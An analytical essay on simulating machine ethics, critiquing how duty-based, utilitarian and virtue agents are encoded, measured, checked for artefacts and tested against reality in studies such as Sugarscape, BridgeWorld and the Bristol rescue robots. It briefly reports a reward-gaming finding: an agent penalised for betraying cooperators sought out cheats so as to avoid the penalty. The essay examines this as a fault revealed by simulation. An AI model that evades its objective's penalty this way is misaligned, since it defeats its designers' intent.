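In Chhabra and colleagues' message network, a single hostile agent could eventually drag down every deontic agent connected to it. In Tennant and colleagues' games, deontological agents kept cooperating with partners who exploited them. Both results hold for the programs tested, but those programs worked differently. Chhabra and colleagues gave their agents no fixed rules and let them copy their neighbours, while Tennant and colleagues gave theirs one rule and a penalty for breaking it. A reader who relied only on the labels would conclude from the first study that duty-based agents are too easily influenced and from the second that they are much too rigid.

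Bench-Capon explains that an agent that cannot make forbidden moves only follows rules and does not itself apply Kant's theory. Kant also expected people to find the rules by reason and to follow them for the sake of the moral law, but here both tasks stay with the designer. A consequentialist designer who worked out in advance which rules have the best results could build the same agent.

*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) makes a similar criticism of ETHICS, a set of questions meant to measure how well language models follow different moral theories. The deontology questions test whether a model can obey given rules, but every major theory allows for following rules. Rule utilitarians, for example, follow rules because having them makes people better off. The theories differ in what is basic and what is derived from it, and that difference may never appear in an agent's behaviour.

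Moral theories also rely on a reader who already has common sense. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is too obvious for philosophers to need to discuss, but a programmer still has to make sure that the machine gets it right. Programmers who encode a theory therefore have to add many judgements that it doesn't contain, and two programmers will add different ones.

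One remedy is to have several teams encode each theory independently, preferably including people who believe in it. Suppose three versions of duty cooperate in 20%, 60% and 95% of encounters, and three versions of utilitarianism in 55%, 65% and 90%. The averages, 58% and 70%, differ by 12 points, while the best and worst versions of duty differ by 75, so the choice of programmer matters more than the choice of theory. Researchers who tested only one encoding of each theory could not tell whether a difference came from the theory or the programmer.

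The problem is less serious for an engineer than for a philosopher. A company that wants to know whether its own program is safe in a crowd can test that program and ignore which ethical theory it is labeled with. But it cannot treat a published result about "utilitarian agents" as evidence about its own utilitarian program.

### Judging every theory by survival

Survival and total wealth are consequences, and adding them up over a population is close to what a utilitarian does. Bench-Capon's ant obeys the rules and is shot by an armed grasshopper. A consequentialist would say the ant chose the wrong action, and a table of survival rates also counts it as a failure, but a deontologist would say it acted rightly and died a martyr.

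Kremer-Herman and colleagues argue that their measures are biased the other way. They say Sugarscape's statistics favour agents that collect resources, so the utilitarians won despite a handicap. This is plausible for average wealth, which was higher in the greedy societies. It is less plausible for population and total wealth, since those are sums over everyone and only the utilitarian agents were trying to maximise such a sum with equal weights. The team also calls its measures "necessary pillars" of a successful society and says that a deficiency in any of them points to possible failure. By that standard, the utilitarians' higher death rate and lower average wealth should have counted against them. The team explains both away, so the ranking rests on its own judgement and not on the measures alone.

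There is still a good case for measuring whole societies. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* quotes the view that any plausible theory covers consequences, rules and virtues. Kantians can object to a principle that would destroy the society that adopts it, and virtue ethicists want people to flourish, which requires them to survive. Extinction is therefore a bad outcome under almost any theory. This makes survival a good minimum standard, but it is a poor way to rank the societies that meet it.

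Researchers could add other measures, such as how often an agent dies because the happiness of others outweighed its own. Sugarscape already calculates the happiness of each agent that a move would affect, so it could count these deaths. Suppose that 245 of 250 agents survive in a society that kills a few to feed the rest, and 240 survive in one that never does this. The first society would rank higher on survival but lower on a measure of rights.

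Even a count of violations does not fully capture duty ethics. Many deontologists hold that you must not kill one person even to prevent someone else from murdering five. A society whose agents obey that rule may have more killings than one whose agents break it to prevent murders, so a low count is again a consequence that a utilitarian could pursue.

Researchers can also judge agents by how outcomes are distributed. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues designed Elessar agents, which weigh the values of several users when deciding which social norm to follow. They based their simulations on a survey of people's values and measured fairness by a Rawlsian standard, along with how satisfying the users' social experience was. Elessar agents did better than the comparison agents on both. These measures come closer to what people care about than a head count does, although a utilitarian could object to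 the Rawlsian standard just as a Kantian objects to using survival as the measure. People can also rate the agents' conduct directly, as the two ethicists did for the medication robot, but their ratings depend on what the researcher asks them to consider.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues propose a new resource called "nice", which agents would earn by behaving ethically and could trade. They hope it will offer a neutral way to compare utilitarians with Aristotelians. But somebody has to decide which acts earn it. Awarding a unit for a white lie that comforts a neighbour favours utilitarians over Kantians, and deducting one does the reverse.

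We can judge some results without a neutral measure because the agents failed by their own standard. Tennant and colleagues' equality agents produced less equality than agents that were not rewarded for it. The Bristol robot's only moral aim was to keep humans safe, but it let both humans fall in 14 of 33 runs. Such cases are the most useful moral findings in this literature because a theory's supporters and critics can agree that something went wrong.

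### Errors and artefacts

A fair measure is of little use if the result comes from a programming detail that nobody thought important. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two ways this happens. An *error* is a mismatch between what the developer thinks the program does and what it does, such as a loop that skips some agents. Every model also has core assumptions, which the developer considers important to the question, and accessory ones, which are there only because the program needs them to run. An *artefact* is a result that an accessory assumption causes without the developer realising it, and it can occur even when the program works as intended. For example, a modeller might choose square cells for convenience and report a finding that disappears on a grid of hexagons.

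Even a tiny rounding error can cause a simulated agent to die. On most computers, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, because the machine stores most decimals only approximately. When Kremer-Herman and Gupta rebuilt Sugarscape, they allowed fractional amounts of sugar and spice instead of only whole numbers. If such a program treats any store below zero as starvation, an agent that has 0.6 units, lends 0.4 and eats 0.2 will die although it had exactly enough.

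Some of the starvation among praise-seekers in BridgeWorld may be an artefact. An agent in Stenseke's program asks for directions only if its generosity is below 0.5, because a more generous agent counts as too selfless to ask. An agent at or above that limit has to find the food by itself each time it moves. It needs 4 units over four days, but would collect about 2.4 if it guessed at random until it succeeded, or 3.1 if it never tried an empty island twice. Praise makes agents more generous, so some praise-seekers may starve because they have stopped asking for directions, not because they give too much away. Removing the limit and rerunning the program would show how much of the starvation the limit causes.

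That would be a small *sensitivity analysis*, in which researchers change the assumptions and see whether the result changes too. Running many seeds is a different check, because all the assumptions stay the same. Most of the teams varied something:

- The Seattle group tried 101 levels of selfishness and runs ten times as long, and later changed the loot and the number of tribes.
- Chhabra and colleagues varied the settings of their agents and the energy limit.
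- Tennant and colleagues varied the game, the length of training and the weight on equality.
- Piatti and colleagues told the same story about fish, sheep and pollution, and two other teams reworded their prompts.
- Ajmeri and colleagues changed the size of the society and how closely its members were connected, and their results held.
- Geisslinger varied the weights and the limit on acceptable risk.

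Artefacts come from settings that don't interest researchers, who therefore tend not to vary them. In Sugarscape, an obvious possible source is the discount on future happiness, which the team kept at 0.5. Changing one setting at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Ten assumptions with three options each give 59,049 versions of a model, and running each with 500 seeds would take almost 30 million runs, so researchers can test only a sample of the versions.

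A stricter check is independent replication, in which another team writes its own program from the published description instead of rerunning the original code. Kremer-Herman and colleagues publish their program and settings so that anyone can reproduce each run exactly, but doing so also reproduces any mistakes. Galán and colleagues add that papers usually describe an idealised model, while the results come from a program that approximates it. A team that rebuilt SPECTRA from its printed algorithm, for example, would soon discover the missing minus sign.

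Kremer-Herman and Gupta's new version of Sugarscape is the most thorough replication among these cases, but it covers only the original model, which had no ethical theories. The disease experiment produced unexpected extinctions, and in another experiment four of the 20 additional seeds did not produce the wild population swings that the book describes. Kremer-Herman and Gupta could not always tell why results differed, because the book omits many settings. GovSim has had a separate reproducibility study, but the moral findings from Sugarscape, SPECTRA and BridgeWorld still appear to come only from each team's own program.

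Galán and colleagues also recommend solving simplified versions of a model mathematically. This takes little work, and for the message network a few lines of algebra predict most of the results. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* reports that Louise Dennis and colleagues used a more powerful method for the Bristol robots. They rebuilt a version of the experiment as a software agent and checked it with a model checker, a program that examines every state the agent can reach. Such a check can prove that the robot chooses as its designers intended, but not that people will walk in straight lines. It was also not fully independent, because Winfield was a co-author.

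Checks like these are called verification. Validation, in Galán and colleagues' sense, means checking whether a model is good enough for its purpose. *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Moss, 2008) places models on a spectrum from theory-driven to evidence-driven and considers which tests suit each end. BridgeWorld is near the theory-driven end, since no real archipelago exists to compare it with. The Munich planner takes its harm estimates from accident records, so researchers can at least check the estimates against new accidents.

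### Four gaps between simulation and street

The simulation-to-reality gap has several sources, and each needs a different remedy.

Perception is the most basic difference. A Sugarscape agent can read exactly how much sugar its neighbour has, but a car has to work from camera images and probabilities. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the yes-or-no statements that a moral rule needs. If the software assigns a 62% probability that a shape is a child, a car that treats anything above 50% as a child will brake, and one that requires 70% will not, even though both follow the same rule. They also describe a system that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" and chooses the least unethical action. It relies on other software to identify which actions would violate which principle. Even if the system's reasoning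 were flawless, the car could still hit someone whom the other software had missed.

In cars and robots, the action carried out can also differ from the one chosen. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 12 metres to brake to a stop if it can slow by 8 metres per second every second, as on a good dry road. On a slippery road that halves its braking power, it needs 24 metres. If its planner assumes a dry road and starts braking 15 metres before a pedestrian, the car would hit her at about 31 kilometres per hour, although 15 metres would have been enough on dry asphalt. Engineers understand this kind of error well and can measure it on a track.

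Human response is harder to test because people learn. The "human" in the NAO experiments and the drivers behind the altruistic cars were all programs, and a week on a test track would show only how people react to an altruistic car while it is still new to them.

The mix of machines also changes over time. In Sugarscape, at least about 40% of the agents had to be utilitarians before more than half of the societies ended up larger than they began. A new kind of car starts as a tiny share of the traffic, so results from uniform populations describe a situation that might be decades away or never arrive. The most relevant simulation for a manufacturer would make its cars 1% or 5% of the traffic, alongside human drivers and competitors' cars. Kremer-Herman and Jiang warn that a purely selfless agent will be exploited in a mixed population, and a manufacturer would want to know how much its cars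 could concede before they were exploited.

### Test cases and a robotic saint

Testing a finished machine requires a way to choose situations and decide whether the machine passed. *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues at King's College London, proposes a framework for this. The framework treats the machine as a black box, so it would work on another company's product.

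The test runs in a loop. The people concerned, such as passengers or patients, supply an ethical model. A generator searches for situations likely to expose a violation or bring two principles into conflict, and the machine responds to them. An analyser passes or fails each response. The people then review a sample of these verdicts, and a learning program adjusts the ethical model wherever they disagree with one. The loop ends when they find no more verdicts to dispute. The machine may have failed many tests by then, but everyone using that model accepts the reasons for the failures.

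Akintunde and colleagues provide a template for each family of theories, with a tolerance ε for how far the machine may fall short:

- For deontology, every action has a value. The machine passes if the value of its last action is within ε of the best available one.
- For consequentialism, the values depend on how a whole sequence of actions affects everyone, and the machine passes if its total is within ε of the best possible total.
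- For virtue ethics, the standard is a "robotic saint", a collection of model responses. Everything the machine does must be close to something the saint does, and the reverse. A milder version asks only that the machine become more like the saint over time.

Their example is a car with an ambulance behind it. Blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. With a tolerance of, say, 0.2, the deontological template gives these verdicts on a car that stays where it is:

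| If the car gave way, it would | Best available value | Value of blocking | Shortfall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm nobody | 0 | −1 | 1 | Fail |
| Damage another car | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Fail |
| Hit a pedestrian | −1 | −1 | 0 | Pass |

The framework's main strength is that it makes disagreements precise. Somebody who thinks the car should never damage another vehicle can point to the −0.5 and propose a different number. But the test also has the encoding problem. Choosing the least bad of several numbers is a strange way to represent duties, and many deontologists would refuse to assign a number to hitting a pedestrian. The template also evaluates only the last action, so a car that blocked the ambulance for 20 seconds and then moved would pass unless the tester also checked the earlier moments.

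Akintunde and colleagues suggest learning the saint's behaviour from driving records, with accidents as examples of what to avoid. The saint would then be partly modelled on reckless drivers who have been lucky so far, just as lucky rescuers could become exemplars in BridgeWorld. The machine must also match everything the saint does, so a car that was gentler than the saint in every situation could fail.

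Akintunde and colleagues present an initial proposal, without test results, in which one machine faces one tester. A researcher could extend it by running thousands of simulated mixed populations, picking out the moments when things went wrong, and giving those to the generator as test cases. The simulation would then only have to find situations worth testing, so an error in it would waste an afternoon on the track rather than produce a wrong verdict.

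### Predictions that a physical trial can check

A prediction about robots is useful when researchers specify the exact program, the mix of agents and a quantity that means the same thing in the simulation and the physical trial. Before the trial, they publish a predicted value for that quantity with a margin of error, and say which result would prove them wrong. "Utilitarian societies flourish" cannot be checked with robots because it specifies none of these.

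The Bristol experiment would be a good place to start. The original robot saved at least one of two humans in 58% of runs. Suppose a simulation predicts that a robot that finishes every rescue it begins will save at least one in 90% of runs. About 30 physical runs of each version would usually be enough to tell those rates apart. The team could then add a second ethical robot, making a very small society, and predict how often both would rush to the same human. The trial might take a few days.

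Predictions about cars would need more careful testing. A simulation might predict that when three cars in ten make room, the share of drivers who merge at the first attempt rises from 60% to 85%, and that half of this gain disappears by the tenth session as drivers learn to push in. Researchers could test this on a closed track with volunteers. They should also predict the intermediate steps, such as how large a gap the cars leave and how soon drivers start to take advantage of it. Otherwise the final figure could be right only because a mistake about the cars cancelled a mistake about the drivers.

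### How much weight a simulation can bear

The best argument for simulation is that failure does almost no harm. The Seattle group could let hundreds of simulated societies die out to learn where selfishness becomes dangerous. Simulation also makes rare events practical to study. If a fault appears once in 10,000 encounters, a researcher needs about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which may take a computer minutes but would take a care home years. Researchers can also change one number in a simulation to test how polite cars perform on streets full of hostile ones, an experiment no city would allow a company to run on its real streets.

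Simulations have already revealed faults that would be hard to guess. In work by Tennant and colleagues, an agent with a duty not to betray cooperators sought out cheats, and once the researchers had seen this happen, they could explain exactly why. The explanation also applies outside the simulation, because any designer who encodes a duty as a penalty can ask whether the machine could avoid the penalty by avoiding the people it has duties to. A failure that researchers can explain in this way is better evidence about real machines than any success rate.

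Critics can reply that the simulations include only the rare events and hostile agents that someone thought of, at frequencies that someone assumed. Running the program a million times makes the result more precise but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. Much of the societies' behavior also followed from the formulas, so the simulation sometimes only attached an impressive number to a result the designer had built in. An official who reads that utilitarian societies survived in 100 runs out of 100 may trust that figure as much as a crash test, though nobody has shown that success in such a world predicts anything about performance on a real road. I find this objection convincing against using simulated societies to approve a machine, but not against using them to reject a design or decide what to test next.

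A moral conclusion requires further assumptions. A simulation can support a statement such as "if agents follow this rule in a world like this, most of them will starve". To conclude that the rule is wrong, you also have to believe that the real world is similar in the relevant ways and that starvation matters more than whatever the rule protects. The simulation provides no evidence for that value judgment, but it can correct the factual part of a moral argument. People often defend or attack a principle by guessing what would happen if everyone adopted it.

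Kremer-Herman and colleagues go further at one point, writing that putting Bentham's theory into Sugarscape had good results and that developers should "therefore" have to disclose the moral reasoning in their products. Disclosure may well be a good policy, but the experiment is irrelevant to it, because people would have just as much reason to know how a car weighs their lives if all the utilitarian agents had starved.
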